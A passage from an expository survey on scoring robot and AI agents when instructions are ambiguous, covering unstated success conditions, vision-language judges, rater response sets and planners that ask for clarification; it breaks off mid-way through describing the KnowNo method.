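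There is also no sharp line between stated and unstated conditions. Song and colleagues require success to last for one second, although the instructions don't say so. They are right to, because nobody who asks for a stack of blocks wants one that is already falling over. But they are relying on what people ordinarily want from a stack, just as an evaluator who fails the metal bowl is relying on what people ordinarily want from a microwave.

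Evaluators can address the worries about comparing and interpreting scores by publishing every condition and reporting the result for each one separately. A policy that put the stapler on the mat at a slight angle would then score one success and one failure instead of an unexplained zero. The fairness objection is harder to answer, because it is wrong to mark a robot down for breaking a rule it had no way of knowing. Evaluators therefore have to be selective about which conditions they add.

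### Telling a legitimate condition from an arbitrary one

Before enforcing an unstated constraint, an evaluator can ask whether most speakers would endorse it, whether the agent could have known about it, and how serious a violation would be.

Whether speakers endorse a constraint depends on how the evaluator asks. Almost everyone agrees that a robot should be careful, but fewer people would wait ten minutes for a bowl of soup. It is better to show speakers a particular attempt, without mentioning the check, along with what they would have given up if the robot had respected the condition, and ask whether the attempt would satisfy them. ElMallah and colleagues didn't consult residents, and they acknowledge that their checks encode prescribed policies. Astra switched off a resident's stove while she was cooking and recognised her about 15 seconds later. Some people would be annoyed by this,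 while others might prefer a robot that acts first when it hears a smoke alarm.

An agent can learn of a condition from common knowledge, by looking around, from what the person has been doing, or by asking. ElMallah and colleagues justify the cooking check on the grounds that the resident is there and the robot can look before it acts. In the related task where a pan is overheating, the robot had time to look, because the oil takes 170 seconds to ignite and the models that took a picture before intervening typically needed 17 to 25 seconds of simulated time. A practical test is to give people the same information as the agent, as Wan and colleagues did. If most of them can't work out the condition either, the agent shouldn't lose marks for missing it.

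An agent may also be able to detect that an instruction is ambiguous without being able to resolve it. If a user tells it to delete "the old one" and it finds four candidates, it is fair to penalise the agent for deleting one without asking.

Severity affects how many speakers need to care. Suppose that a share *q* of speakers would suffer harm *H* from a breach, and that respecting the condition costs *c* on every attempt, measured in the same units. Enforcing it is worthwhile on average if

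*qH* > *c*

If 5% of speakers would suffer a harm of 100 without the condition, it is worth a burden of up to 5 per attempt, even though the other 95% don't need it. A robot that makes sandwiches should therefore keep nuts away from other food unless it knows that nobody in the house has an allergy. If the harm were only 1, the condition would be worth a burden of no more than 0.05. Evaluators will seldom have precise figures, but rough ones are enough for the clear cases.

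The table applies these questions to conditions from this example and earlier ones. The endorsement entries are guesses that an evaluator would need to check with real speakers.

| Condition | Would speakers endorse it? | Could the agent know? | How bad is a breach? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stapler lies straight on the mat | Hardly any | No | Trivial | Drop it |
| The bottle's base is in an unmarked 22 mm band | Hardly any | No | Trivial | Drop it |
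| No metal in the microwave | Nearly all | Yes | Fire or damage | Fail the attempt |
| The robot holds a hot pan by its handle | Many | Yes | Depends on the gripper and the contents | Report separately |
| The stove stays on while someone cooks | Probably most | Yes, by looking | Usually minor | Report separately |
| The agent asks before deleting one of several "old" files | Most | Yes, by listing them | Possibly permanent | Fail the attempt |
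| The agent avoids a data source that nobody said was off limits | The owner would | No | Possibly serious | State the rule first |

An evaluator should ask what each condition is for. People pick up a hot pan by the handle to avoid burning their hands. A steel gripper doesn't have that problem, although it might spill the contents if it grips the rim. The rule about the mug is easier to defend because it keeps the gripper off the part that someone will drink from.

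In the data source case, the answers conflict, so how to score the breach depends on the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent is safe to deploy should record the breach, because the damage is real whoever is at fault. If the purpose is to compare how well agents understand instructions, the breach should count only if the agents could have found out about the rule.

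Speakers also differ, and a few owners will want the stapler perfectly straight. Because most people do not care and a crooked stapler does no harm, it is reasonable to expect those owners to say that they want it straight.

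## How a judge supplies its own reading

An evaluator can use a learned judge, usually a vision-language model, instead of writing conditions into a checker. Such a model can score any task that can be described in words, so researchers use it to compare policies, filter training data and reward robots during training. But when an instruction is unclear, the model has to pick a reading, or act as if it had, and the verdict doesn't show which one.

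### From frames to a verdict

Wu and Gao (2026), in *OSCAR*, give the full prompt of one such judge. OSCAR generates videos of what a robot would do, so that researchers can test policies without running a real robot. To score a video, they send 32 evenly spaced frames to GPT-5, a general-purpose model from 2025, along with the robot's instruction and a short prompt. GPT-5 returns a success flag of 0 or 1, a progress score from 0 to 100 and a one-sentence reason. In the prompt, they tell it to set the flag to 1 only if the task is "fully completed as described".

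Suppose the instruction is "Put the bowl near the sink", and a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The robot sets the plastic bowl down 20 cm from the sink. Its arm knocks the bowl while withdrawing, and the bowl ends up 40 cm from the sink.

Even a judge that saw all this perfectly would still have to decide what the instruction means. The speaker may have meant the plastic bowl, the metal one or either. The judge must also decide whether 40 cm counts as near or only 20 cm does, and if only 20 cm does, whether a moment at that distance is enough. The phrase "fully completed as described" calls for strict scoring, but the description leaves these questions open.

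Some prompts define success more fully than others. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) presents an open model trained to judge robot videos. The model receives ten frames and, where available, the last frame from each extra camera. Under its definition, the robot must have completed the instruction by the end of the attempt, and a dropped object, an incorrect placement or the wrong task counts as failure. An attempt in which the bowl was near the sink only briefly therefore fails, but the definition doesn't specify what makes a placement incorrect.

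If the judge returns 0, the evaluator can't tell whether the judge took the speaker to mean the metal bowl, thought 40 cm was too far or misjudged the distance. A one-sentence reason helps a little. "The bowl is not near the sink" rules out the first explanation but doesn't show how near the bowl should have been. The stated reason also may not be what determined the flag.

RoboJev gives no reason. It compares the model's scores for two possible answers, "false" (*z₀*) and "true" (*z₁*), and turns them into a probability of success:

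*p* = exp((*z₁* + *b₁*)/*T*) ÷ [exp((*z₀* + *b₀*)/*T*) + exp((*z₁* + *b₁*)/*T*)]

The constants *b₀*, *b₁* and *T* are fitted on separate videos to bring the probabilities closer to the observed success rates. A probability carries more information than a flag, but it combines doubt about what the instruction meant with doubt about what happened. A judge should return 0.5 when the plastic bowl is clearly visible but the judge gives each bowl even odds of being the intended one. It should also return 0.5 when the intended bowl is clear but it can't tell whether that bowl moved.

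### How often judges agree with people

Wu and Gao tested their judge on 100 videos of real robots, half of which people had labelled as successes. The judge matched the human label on 78. It recognised 33 of the 50 successes (a recall of 0.66) and 45 of the 50 failures (a specificity of 0.90).

Wu and Gao conclude that the judge under-reports success. That is true of this balanced sample, but it depends on how often the robot succeeds. If people would pass a share *s* of a policy's attempts, and the judge makes errors at the same rates, it will pass

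0.66*s* + 0.10(1 − *s*) = 0.10 + 0.56*s*

A policy with a true success rate of 50% would score 38%, but one with a true rate of 10% would score about 16%. The judge overstates success rates below roughly 23%. It also shrinks the difference between any two policies' success rates to a little over half its real size.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge gets right, so guessing scores 50%. The table compares its best result with those of the other two judges.

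| Judge | Videos | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR's judge (GPT-5) | 100 real clips | 78% |
| RoboJev | 268 from a robot type it had trained on | 95.2% (balanced) |
| RoboJev | 459 from laboratory and robot set-ups it hadn't trained on | 78.2% (balanced) |
| RoboJev | 135 clear clips that hobbyists and others had shared | 93.3% |
| Best of 13 in FailBench (Gemini 3 Flash) | 13 sources with both outcomes | 77% (balanced, averaged over sources) |

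The figures near 95% come from familiar or clear cases. On the unfamiliar set-ups, RoboJev did no better than the model it was built from, which scored 79.4% with the same frames. One person labelled the original 200 clips from the wider robotics community and marked 65 as unclear. Chen published those 65 but left them out of the score. RoboJev was right on 126 of the other 135, so its accuracy on all 200 would be between 63% and 95.5%, depending on how one counts the unclear ones.

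FailBench keeps the labels that each source's own recorders assigned. This avoids imposing one team's opinion on all the videos, but "success" may then have 14 slightly different definitions. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90% on one source and 60% on another, which covers precise assembly work. Navasardyan and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to how much of the evidence a camera can show, since it is hard to see whether a peg is fully seated. That is plausible for assembly, but different standards are harder to rule out elsewhere. Guardian, a judge trained to detect robot failures, scored 85% on one of the sources released with it, the best of all 13 judges, but averaged only 63%. It may have learned what those videos look like, or what their makers counted as failure.

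Judges also differ in whether they lean towards success or failure when the evidence is unclear. Navasardyan and colleagues read the reasoning of one strong model, Gemma 4 31B, and found that it tended to assume success in such cases. GPT-5 in OSCAR more often erred towards failure, and two of the specialised judges in FailBench answered "failure" to almost everything. The prompts and videos also differed, so we can't attribute these differences to the models alone. Still, replacing one judge with another may change the standard for success as well as the accuracy.

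### Errors of sight and differences of reading

None of these percentages separates what a judge failed to see from how it interpreted the instruction. Wu and Gao describe a disagreement over a task to put food on a plate. The judge watched a video that OSCAR generated to imitate the real robot. In the video, the arm reached the target and moved it, and the judge returned failure. A person who had watched the real robot gave credit for partial progress. The two may have disagreed about how complete "fully completed" has to be, or the video may have differed from what the real robot did.

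To separate the two kinds of error, an experimenter has to hold one source of error fixed and vary the other. Navasardyan and colleagues came close to testing sight alone. They gave Gemini 3 Flash four frames and the task sentence, and asked it to draw a rectangle around the region that would show whether the attempt had worked. They then cropped the video to that rectangle and had the same model judge it with the same prompt. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts and made 160 correct ones wrong, and average balanced accuracy rose from 77.3% to 79.7%.

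A better view therefore helps a little, but the test doesn't measure sight alone, because whoever draws the rectangle has to know what the instruction refers to. If the model draws it around the plastic bowl and leaves out the metal one, it has chosen a reading of the instruction before the judging starts.

The reverse experiment keeps the video and changes the words. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that learned reward models can give contradictory rewards to a single robot trajectory when the instruction is paraphrased. Poor visual perception can't explain the contradiction, because the trajectory is the same each time. But a faithful paraphrase shouldn't change the reading either, so the contradiction shows that the judge is sensitive to wording, but not which reading it adopted. Chen calls this a known failure of such models but didn't test RoboJev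 for it.

Guan and colleagues' older experiment is still the most direct way to separate errors of sight from errors of judgement. In it, GPT-4V made few errors of judgement once it knew what had really happened. Someone could repeat the experiment with a current judge and unclear instructions. They would first ask the judge only for facts, such as which bowl moved and where it ended up, then give it a correct description and ask for the verdict. Errors that disappear once the judge has the correct description were errors of sight, and disagreements that remain are more likely to be about the instruction.

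People with a clear view disagree too. In *Hierarchical Prompting with Dual LLM Modules for Robotic Task and Motion Planning* (Źróbek, Pulli and colleagues, 2026), three people rated how well seven final scenes from a robot planner matched the instructions, on a scale from 1 to 10. Four of the scenes appear below. The paper gives only means and standard deviations, but only one set of three whole-number ratings fits each mean and standard deviation.

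| Instruction | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratings this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a bowl of fruits | 9.67 | 0.57 | 9, 10, 10 |
| Place the mug near the fruits | 8.00 | 2.00 | 6, 8, 10 |
| Prepare breakfast | 5.67 | 2.30 | 3, 7, 7 |
| Make a salty snack | 3.00 | 2.64 | 1, 2, 6 |

Two raters considered the salty snack close to a complete failure, while the third rated it above the middle of the scale. Źróbek and colleagues contrast this with tasks that have clear spatial relationships, such as the bowl of fruits. The contrast is weaker than it sounds because there were only three raters, and an average close to 10 leaves little room for disagreement. The raters also disagreed about "near" in the mug task, which is a more ordinary spatial command. The scores don't show whether the raters had different ideas of a snack or some were just more generous. A majority vote with a pass mark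 of 5 would record the snack as a failure.

### Ambiguity collapse

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call it "ambiguity collapse" when a language model settles such questions silently. This happens when a term has several legitimate interpretations and the model produces only one, bypassing the ways people would normally discuss and justify the choice. They use "ambiguity" to cover vagueness as well.

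One of their cases concerns a school district in Iowa that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case because it contains passages that hint at sex. A librarian who sees only a "yes" or "no" can't tell that the case was borderline. The model has also applied its own idea of what the law is for, but its answer looks like a neutral description of the book.

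People and institutions also pick interpretations all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model does so at a much larger scale, that users tend to treat its answer as final, and that courts and similar bodies leave reasons others can challenge. Hand-written checkers also use a fixed threshold for "near", but anyone can read it in the code and challenge it, which is how Song and colleagues found so many bad ones.

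The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how often the harm occurs. The argument also fits some instructions better than others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues exclude cases in which a term clearly has one correct sense. If the speaker had the metal bowl in mind, there is no legitimate dispute about "the bowl", and the judge only lacks that information. The distance between a bowl and a sink doesn't need public deliberation. "Tidy the kitchen" is a better fit, since two members of a household can reasonably want different things.

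The concern about reuse carries over more easily. Once others build on a model's interpretation, it can become the standard. RoboJev's training data include 10,216 community videos labeled by other models. Chen kept a label only if GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave the same verdict with at least 90% confidence, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not disagree if it had also judged the video. Such a filter removes many careless errors. But if these models interpret "near" the same way, RoboJev will probably learn that interpretation. The videos on which they disagree are also missing from this part of its training. Chen acknowledges that requiring agreement may leave shared errors in place.

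Gur-Arieh et al. therefore object to treating consistency as the goal. When five models disagreed about rules for AI behaviour, He et al. looked for ways to make their verdicts converge. Gur-Arieh et al. reply that convergence could be worse than disagreement, because it would suggest that only one reading had ever been possible. For people evaluating robots, the more modest lesson is that agreement among judges is weak evidence that an instruction is clear, particularly if the judges had similar training.

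### What changes when evaluators know the context

The best evidence that missing context affects verdicts comes from written answers, where the judge has no images to misread. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) started from requests such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the right answer may depend on whether the person has high blood pressure. They had language models write up to ten follow-up questions for each request, each with a set of possible answers. They then picked one answer per question to describe an imaginary user. Human raters judged about 76% of the questions important.

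Evaluators compared answers from two models and chose the better one or declared a tie. They did this in one setting with only the request and the two answers, and in another with the context as well, although the models had written their answers without it. For each pair of models, three people judged each of 100 requests, and five automatic judges covered all 1,881. Agreement is the average share of evaluators who sided with the majority, so three people who always split two to one would score 67%. Each arrow in the table goes from the result without context to the result with it.

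| Models compared | Agreement, people | Agreement, automatic judges | Wins, people | Wins, automatic judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% → 75% | 68% → 78% | 40–49 → 41–51 | 39–53 → 54–46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66% → 71% | 64% → 75% | 59–38 → 46–36 | 47.4–47.1 → 45–55 |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71% → 74% | 73% → 81% | 39–54 → 37–50 | 55–39 → 47–53 |

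The automatic judges changed their favourite in all three pairs, although one pair had been nearly tied, while the people didn't change theirs in any. The automatic judges' gains in agreement were statistically significant, but the people's smaller gains in this setting were not. When the answering models also received the context, the people changed their favourite in two of the pairs, but the answers had changed too.

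Malaviya and colleagues also asked evaluators for written justifications and sorted them with GPT-4o. When evaluators had context, 5 to 7 percentage points fewer of their justifications were based on surface features such as style, tone and length. Without context, they apparently relied more on what they could judge from the text alone. Źróbek and colleagues noticed something similar in their raters, who tended to favour natural-looking scenes over strict compliance with the rules.

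The models in this study are old now. Evaluators who saw the context also had to check whether each answer met every point in it before choosing a winner. Using a checklist could by itself increase agreement among evaluators, which complicates the result. The reversals among the automatic judges are more informative, because they show that a ranking of models can depend on which user the judge assumes.

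### Asking for more than one verdict

An evaluator can ask the judge to list the reasonable readings before it rules. This makes the choice between readings visible, though it also makes the answer longer. Because the same model writes the list, it may omit readings the model tends to overlook. In Malaviya and colleagues' check, people found about three-quarters of the generated answer sets complete. Some lists will also include far-fetched readings that somebody has to delete.

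Giving the judge context works well when the context is true. If the speaker said earlier that she wanted to wash the metal bowl, the context should include that. Invented context is riskier because it describes only one possible speaker. This makes verdicts more consistent, but the score then measures how well the robot served that speaker. An evaluator with no record of the speaker's wishes would need to try several contexts and report how much the results vary.

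A third option is to ask for one verdict per reading. For the attempt at the sink, the answers might be:

| Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Either bowl, anywhere within reach of the sink | Success |
| Either bowl, right beside the sink at the end | Failure |
| The metal bowl, anywhere within reach of the sink | Failure |

The evaluator can then apply whichever scoring rule suits the speaker and more easily trace disagreements with human labels. Chen estimates that RoboJev takes 0.26 seconds per verdict and costs about $0.19 per 1,000 verdicts, counting only GPU time. At that rate, twelve readings per attempt would cost about $2.30 per 1,000 attempts. However, nobody has shown that RoboJev responds correctly to instructions that differ by one word.

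The harder problem is that each ambiguity multiplies the number of readings. Three possibilities for the bowl, two for "near" and two for whether the bowl must stay there already make twelve combinations. Asking the judge for the facts is often simpler: which bowl moved, how far from the sink it ended up and whether it was ever closer. The evaluator can then work out all twelve verdicts, and a person can check the facts against the video. This works for objects and distances, but not for "make a salty snack", where nobody knows in advance which facts will matter.

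The most familiar remedy is a rubric, a written list of criteria for the judge to apply. A line such as "either bowl is acceptable" removes an ambiguity. Vagueness is harder to remove, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out, because the rubric's own words have borderline cases. They discuss an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently. A rubric for robots can often use a number instead, but the threshold is then arbitrary, as it is in checkers.

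Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest two ways to handle the vague parts of a rubric. One is to show the judge an accepted example and a rejected one and ask which the new case resembles more. Two photographs can convey "near" better than a definition, but the judge may fix on an irrelevant detail that one of them shares with the new case. The other, which comes from content moderation, is to have the model apply several rewordings of the same policy and send the case to a person if the verdicts differ. This finds borderline cases with little effort, but it misses those where the model applies the same default reading to every wording.

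### Does one reading make scores comparable?

A benchmark designer might reply that a judge should settle on one reading. Two robots can be compared only if they face the same standard, and if a table gives verdicts under twelve readings, every laboratory can quote the verdict that favours its robot. Gur-Arieh and colleagues themselves accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful.

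There is some evidence that a rough standard is good enough for ranking. Wu and Gao used GPT-5 to score seven policies on OSCAR's generated videos, and the resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.85 with those from real-world trials. Seven policies is a small sample, but errors in individual verdicts can apparently cancel out when the same judge scores every policy and the policies differ enough.

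Comparison needs a fixed standard, but a judge's unwritten reading may shift when someone rewords the instruction or when the developer releases a new version of the judge. The scores wouldn't show either change. Even a fixed reading can favour one robot. If the judge always takes "the bowl" to mean the nearest one, a policy that always grabs the nearest object will do well whether or not it understands the instruction.

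The evaluator should choose the reading before seeing the results, to avoid the temptation to pick a favourable one, then write it into the prompt and use it for the main score in every comparison. Verdicts under the other readings can go in a supplement to show whether the ranking depends on that choice. Keeping the videos and recording the exact version of the judge also helps. When a newer judge replaces it, the evaluator can rescore the old attempts and find out how much of a robot's apparent improvement came from the change of judge.

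## Testing a judge when several verdicts are defensible

Evaluators usually check a judge against people before relying on it. Several people rate each item in a validation set, and the judge's accuracy is the share of items on which it matches the gold label, which is usually the majority verdict.

This works well when each item has one right verdict and raters occasionally miss it, but less well when a rater finds two verdicts reasonable. For example, the robot was told to put the bowl "near" the sink and left it 40 cm away. A rater who thinks either answer to "Did the robot carry out the instruction?" is defensible still has to tick "Yes" or "No", so the evaluator never learns that the rater would also have accepted the other answer.

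### Forced choice and response sets

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine how this affects the choice of a judge in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. (An early version was titled *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*.) Guerdan and colleagues had earlier used a valid response set to score systems, and here they study how to test the judges that do the scoring.

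It compares two ways of asking for a rating. In forced choice, the rater picks one option, while in response-set elicitation, the rater ticks every option that could reasonably apply. If the options are "Yes" and "No", the possible response sets are only Yes, only No, or both.

The early version connects the two with a short equation:

*O* = *F* × *E* × *θ*

- *θ* is the distribution of response sets, meaning the share of raters who really hold each set.
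- *E* is the error matrix. For each set that a rater really holds, it gives the probability of reporting that set or a different one, for example because the rater wasn't paying attention.
- *F* is the forced-choice matrix. For each reported set, it gives the probability of picking each option when the rater may pick only one.
- *O* is what the evaluator sees: the share of raters who picked each option.

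Suppose 60% of raters find both Yes and No reasonable for the bowl, and 40% find only No reasonable. Nobody makes a mistake, so *E* changes nothing. Raters who accept both answers pick Yes nine times in ten, perhaps because the robot clearly tried. Then

*O*(Yes) = 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

*O*(No) = 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.46

The gold label is Yes, so the evaluator marks a judge's verdict of No as wrong, even though every rater accepts No and four in ten reject Yes.

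A few errors can reverse this gold label. Suppose one in ten of the raters who accept both answers overlooks the case for Yes and reports only No. The share who report both then falls from 60% to 54%, so the share who pick Yes falls to 0.9 × 0.54 = 48.6%, and the gold label becomes No. The response sets change much less. The share of raters who include Yes falls from 60% to 54%, and every rater still includes No.

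### Why more raters don't help

A very different group of raters could produce the same forced-choice result, with 54% finding only Yes reasonable and 46% finding only No reasonable. In that group, a No verdict from the judge would contradict most of the raters. Hiring more raters would measure the 54% more precisely but wouldn't show which kind of group produced it.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the form has an option for every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a third option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. An "unsure" box isn't a good substitute, because a rater who couldn't see the bowl would tick it too. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, so letting raters tick several points is more practical than listing every combination.

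### Four ways to measure agreement

The rating format determines which agreement measures an evaluator can use. Guerdan and colleagues group these measures into four families, and the table below gives one example of each.

- Hit rate compares the judge's most common forced choice with the gold label.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the distance between the judge's and the raters' distributions of forced choices, so a 54–46 split no longer counts as a unanimous Yes.
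- Coverage checks whether the judge's single answer is one that at least a share *τ* of raters would accept. (The coverage rule for reference answers was a different measure.)
- Mean squared error compares, for each option, the share of raters who include it in their response sets with how often the judge does.

Here are the results for three judges on the bowl, using the original 60–40 example and *τ* = 0.5. Lower is better in the two distance columns.

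| Judge | Hit rate | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Coverage | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only Yes | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Accepts only No | 0 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Accepts both, picks No if forced | 0 | 0.34 | 1 | 0.08 |

The judge that accepts only Yes scores best on both forced-choice measures, although it rejects No, the one answer that all the raters accept. The judge that accepts both answers is closest to the raters' views, but its hit rate is zero because it leans towards No when forced to choose, while the raters lean towards Yes. Using the full distribution of forced choices narrows the gap but doesn't reverse the order. Coverage doesn't distinguish between the three judges.

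The threshold *τ* matters again when someone uses the judge. Someone choosing videos to train a robot on might reject an attempt if even 20% of raters could reasonably call it a failure, whereas someone looking for promising policies might be more lenient. Response sets let each of them decide how to treat doubtful attempts. Forced choices don't, because the raters have already settled those attempts according to their own habits.

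### How much worse the chosen judge did

In the final version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 existing rating tasks, such as judging whether a text was toxic, factual or relevant. They used each agreement measure to select a judge, then examined how well that judge would do in later use, such as deciding which comments to filter out. The judge selected with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

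That is the largest gap Guerdan and colleagues found, so evaluators shouldn't expect one that large on a typical task. In the notes published with the code, they say that such changes in ranking are still common across tasks. In their main illustration, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranked fourth under the standard method. They report that mean squared error on response sets selected much better judges than the forced-choice measures did. For evaluators who have only forced choices, they recommend Jensen–Shannon divergence.

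They attribute the poor selections to the mechanism in the bowl example, in which judges and people accept both answers but differ in which one they pick. Forced choice does less damage if judges and people tend to pick the same answer.

The comparison somewhat favours response sets, because it also uses them to define good performance in later use. Someone who thinks the right standard is a rater's single best answer would not accept that the conventionally selected judge was 31% worse. For unclear instructions, response sets are the better standard, since a rater's single answer may depend on a slight preference between two acceptable verdicts. But the experiments can't settle this, because it is an argument about what to measure.

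### Response sets that nobody collected

A more serious weakness is that Guerdan and colleagues reconstructed some of the human response sets from other data. The toxicity task uses a public collection of online comments whose raters had made forced choices, so in the early version of the paper they had to assume that a share *β* of the raters who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic".

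This assumption has a large effect. Suppose *β* is the same for every comment and a share *p* of raters called a comment toxic. The reconstructed share who would accept "toxic" is *p* + *β*(1 − *p*), which reaches the threshold *τ* when

*p* ≥ (*τ* − *β*)/(1 − *β*)

With *τ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0, a comment counts as toxic if half the raters called it toxic. With *β* = 0.4, one in six is enough. So in this task, allowing for a second reading amounts to using a lower cut-off on the ordinary ratings.

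The early version tested only five judges, and its results are no longer current, but it shows that which judge wins can depend on *β*. The table gives the share of comments on which each judge's filtering decision matched the reconstructed human decision.

| Judge | *β* = 0 | *β* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 42% |
| Mistral Small | 6% | 100% |

Hit rate selected Sonnet in both cases, which was a poor choice at *β* = 0.4. But a response-set measure can also select a bad judge. At *β* = 0, mean squared error selected Mistral Small, which was nearly always wrong there.

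The code published with the final version still takes *β* as an input and sets it to 0.4 in its example. It is better to measure how raters' forced choices relate to their response sets. Guerdan and colleagues say that about 100 pairs of the two kinds of rating are enough to reconstruct the rest "with reasonable fidelity". An evaluator testing a robot judge could collect that many in an afternoon. Without these pairs, the evaluator should try several values of *β* and report whether the same judge wins each time.

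### Finding contested cases in advance

Evaluators can save effort by collecting response sets only for cases where people are likely to disagree. A method from research on laws and policies may help find those cases. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) presents DELTA, which measures how ambiguous a policy is by how much people disagree when they apply it to particular cases.

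For each case, a rater answers whether the policy permits it and, separately, whether the policy prohibits it. The value *x* is 1 if the rater says the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 if the rater says the opposite, and 0.5 if the rater answers yes to both questions or no to both. For example, the rule "students cannot use AI for their homework" doesn't prohibit a student from using AI to quiz herself on course material, but it doesn't clearly permit this either.

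If *x̄* is the average over all the raters, the disagreement on the case is

*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

*d* ranges from 0, when everyone gives the same definite answer, to 1, when the answers average 0.5. A policy's DELTA score is the average of *d* over all its cases.

Dong and colleagues also split *d* into two parts. The first is the average of 4*x*(1 − *x*), which comes from raters who are individually undecided. The second is four times the variance of *x*, which comes from differences between raters. This split distinguishes the two groups of raters that looked the same under forced choice. In the table, "Yes" for the bowl means "permitted", and raters who accept both answers have a value of 0.5.

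| Raters | Total disagreement | Undecided individuals | Differences between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% accept both, 40% only No | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| 54% only Yes, 46% only No | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

Raters' individual uncertainty and their disagreement with each other may call for different remedies. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen and Zhang in which giving raters more context reduced their individual uncertainty, and letting them discuss the items reduced their disagreement. Using the same remedy for everything tended to improve one and worsen the other.

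Dong and colleagues find difficult cases by giving GPT-5 two policies on the same subject and asking for cases that comply with one and violate the other. The policies usually have similar aims, so the model has to look for small differences in wording. They also have GPT-5 invent raters in opposing pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then answers the two questions as each rater. A typical run has 30 simulated raters and 50 to 60 cases.

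An evaluator could do something similar with "near the sink", which can mean within reach of the sink or right beside it. A bowl 40 cm away probably fits only the first reading, so it is a good case to show people with the original instruction. If they disagree, the evaluator can collect response sets for similar attempts or reword the instruction. To flag particular attempts, the evaluator needs *d* for each case, because the average doesn't show which cases are contested.

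The evidence for the automated version is preliminary. Dong and colleagues report a substantial correlation between simulated and human raters' scores in one subject area, university rules on speech. The method also identified policies that sounded decisive but caused disagreement, which simply asking a model to rate their ambiguity failed to do. When they told a model to adopt a rater's identity and answer directly, the answers varied too little, so they had to have it write a paragraph about that person's values first. Simulated raters may therefore miss some disagreements, and a low score from them is a poor reason to skip checking with people.

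The method also deliberately looks for difficult cases, so a high score doesn't mean people would disagree about most ordinary attempts. Dong and colleagues say scores are comparable only between policies tested with the same cases and raters.

### Effort, excessive ticking and error

Response sets may take more effort to collect. In their notes, Guerdan and colleagues expect little extra work on yes-or-no questions, where raters may even save time because they don't have to choose between two reasonable answers. They think questions with many options could take longer, but they acknowledge that the extra effort needs more research. Most robot evaluations ask only whether an attempt succeeded, so the extra effort should usually be small.

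Wording the form well can matter more than hiring additional raters. In simulations for the early version of the paper, Guerdan and colleagues found that a form with an option for every response set let them select equally good judges with one rating per item as an ordinary form did with three. Increasing the number of ratings from one to three also helped more than choosing a better agreement measure. These results come from random numbers, so the benefit could be quite different with real raters.

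Raters may also tick too many answers. If enough cautious or lazy raters ticked both answers every time, any judge would pass on coverage. Guerdan and colleagues reply that forced choice only hides the uncertainty, while response sets let the evaluator decide how to resolve it. That is a good defence of honest double ticks, but it doesn't help the evaluator recognise careless ones. To catch those, the evaluator can include some attempts with only one defensible verdict, such as a bowl that never left the counter, and see who ticks both. Raters can also give a short reason for each tick, such as "Yes, because she could still reach it from the sink", so that somebody else can assess their reading of the instruction.

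Raters may disagree because one of them misjudged the distance, not because they understood "near" differently. Guerdan and colleagues found in their simulations that rater error usually affected the ranking of judges less than forced choice did, because the same human errors count against all the judges. Rater error still distorts estimates of how accurate any one judge is. The simulations also assumed that the judges made no random errors, which is optimistic. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report in *Rating Roulette* that language model judges are inconsistent with their own ratings.

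Evidence also suggests that much disagreement isn't error. Dong and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked people whether one sentence followed from another. For many pairs, people still disagreed when the researchers collected more judgements or provided more context.

To distinguish ambiguity from inconsistent rating, an evaluator can show the same attempt to the same raters a week later. Under forced choice, a change from Yes to No is hard to interpret, because a rater who accepts both answers may pick a different one each time. The results are easier to interpret with response sets, where raters tick every answer they accept. A rater who ticks both answers both times probably sees two readings, while one who ticks only Yes and then only No has probably made a mistake or changed their mind.

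## Robots that ask for help

When a robot asks which bowl the speaker meant, her answer leaves only one reading, and the evaluator can score the result against it. But every question takes her time, and a robot that asked about everything would be little use, so it needs a way to decide when to ask. The best-known method is KnowNo, the planner that Ren and colleagues introduced with the two-bowl example. It asks whenever a statistical test leaves more than one option open. Some later designs also consider how serious a mistake would be.

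### How KnowNo decides

KnowNo handles "put the bowl in the microwave" in four steps.

1. Propose. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four different next steps, such as "put the plastic bowl in the microwave". A program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
2. Score. The program asks the model which option is correct and has it answer with a single letter. The probability that the model gives to each letter is its confidence in that option.
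3. Filter. Conformal prediction, a statistical method explained below, keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold. The options that remain are the prediction set.
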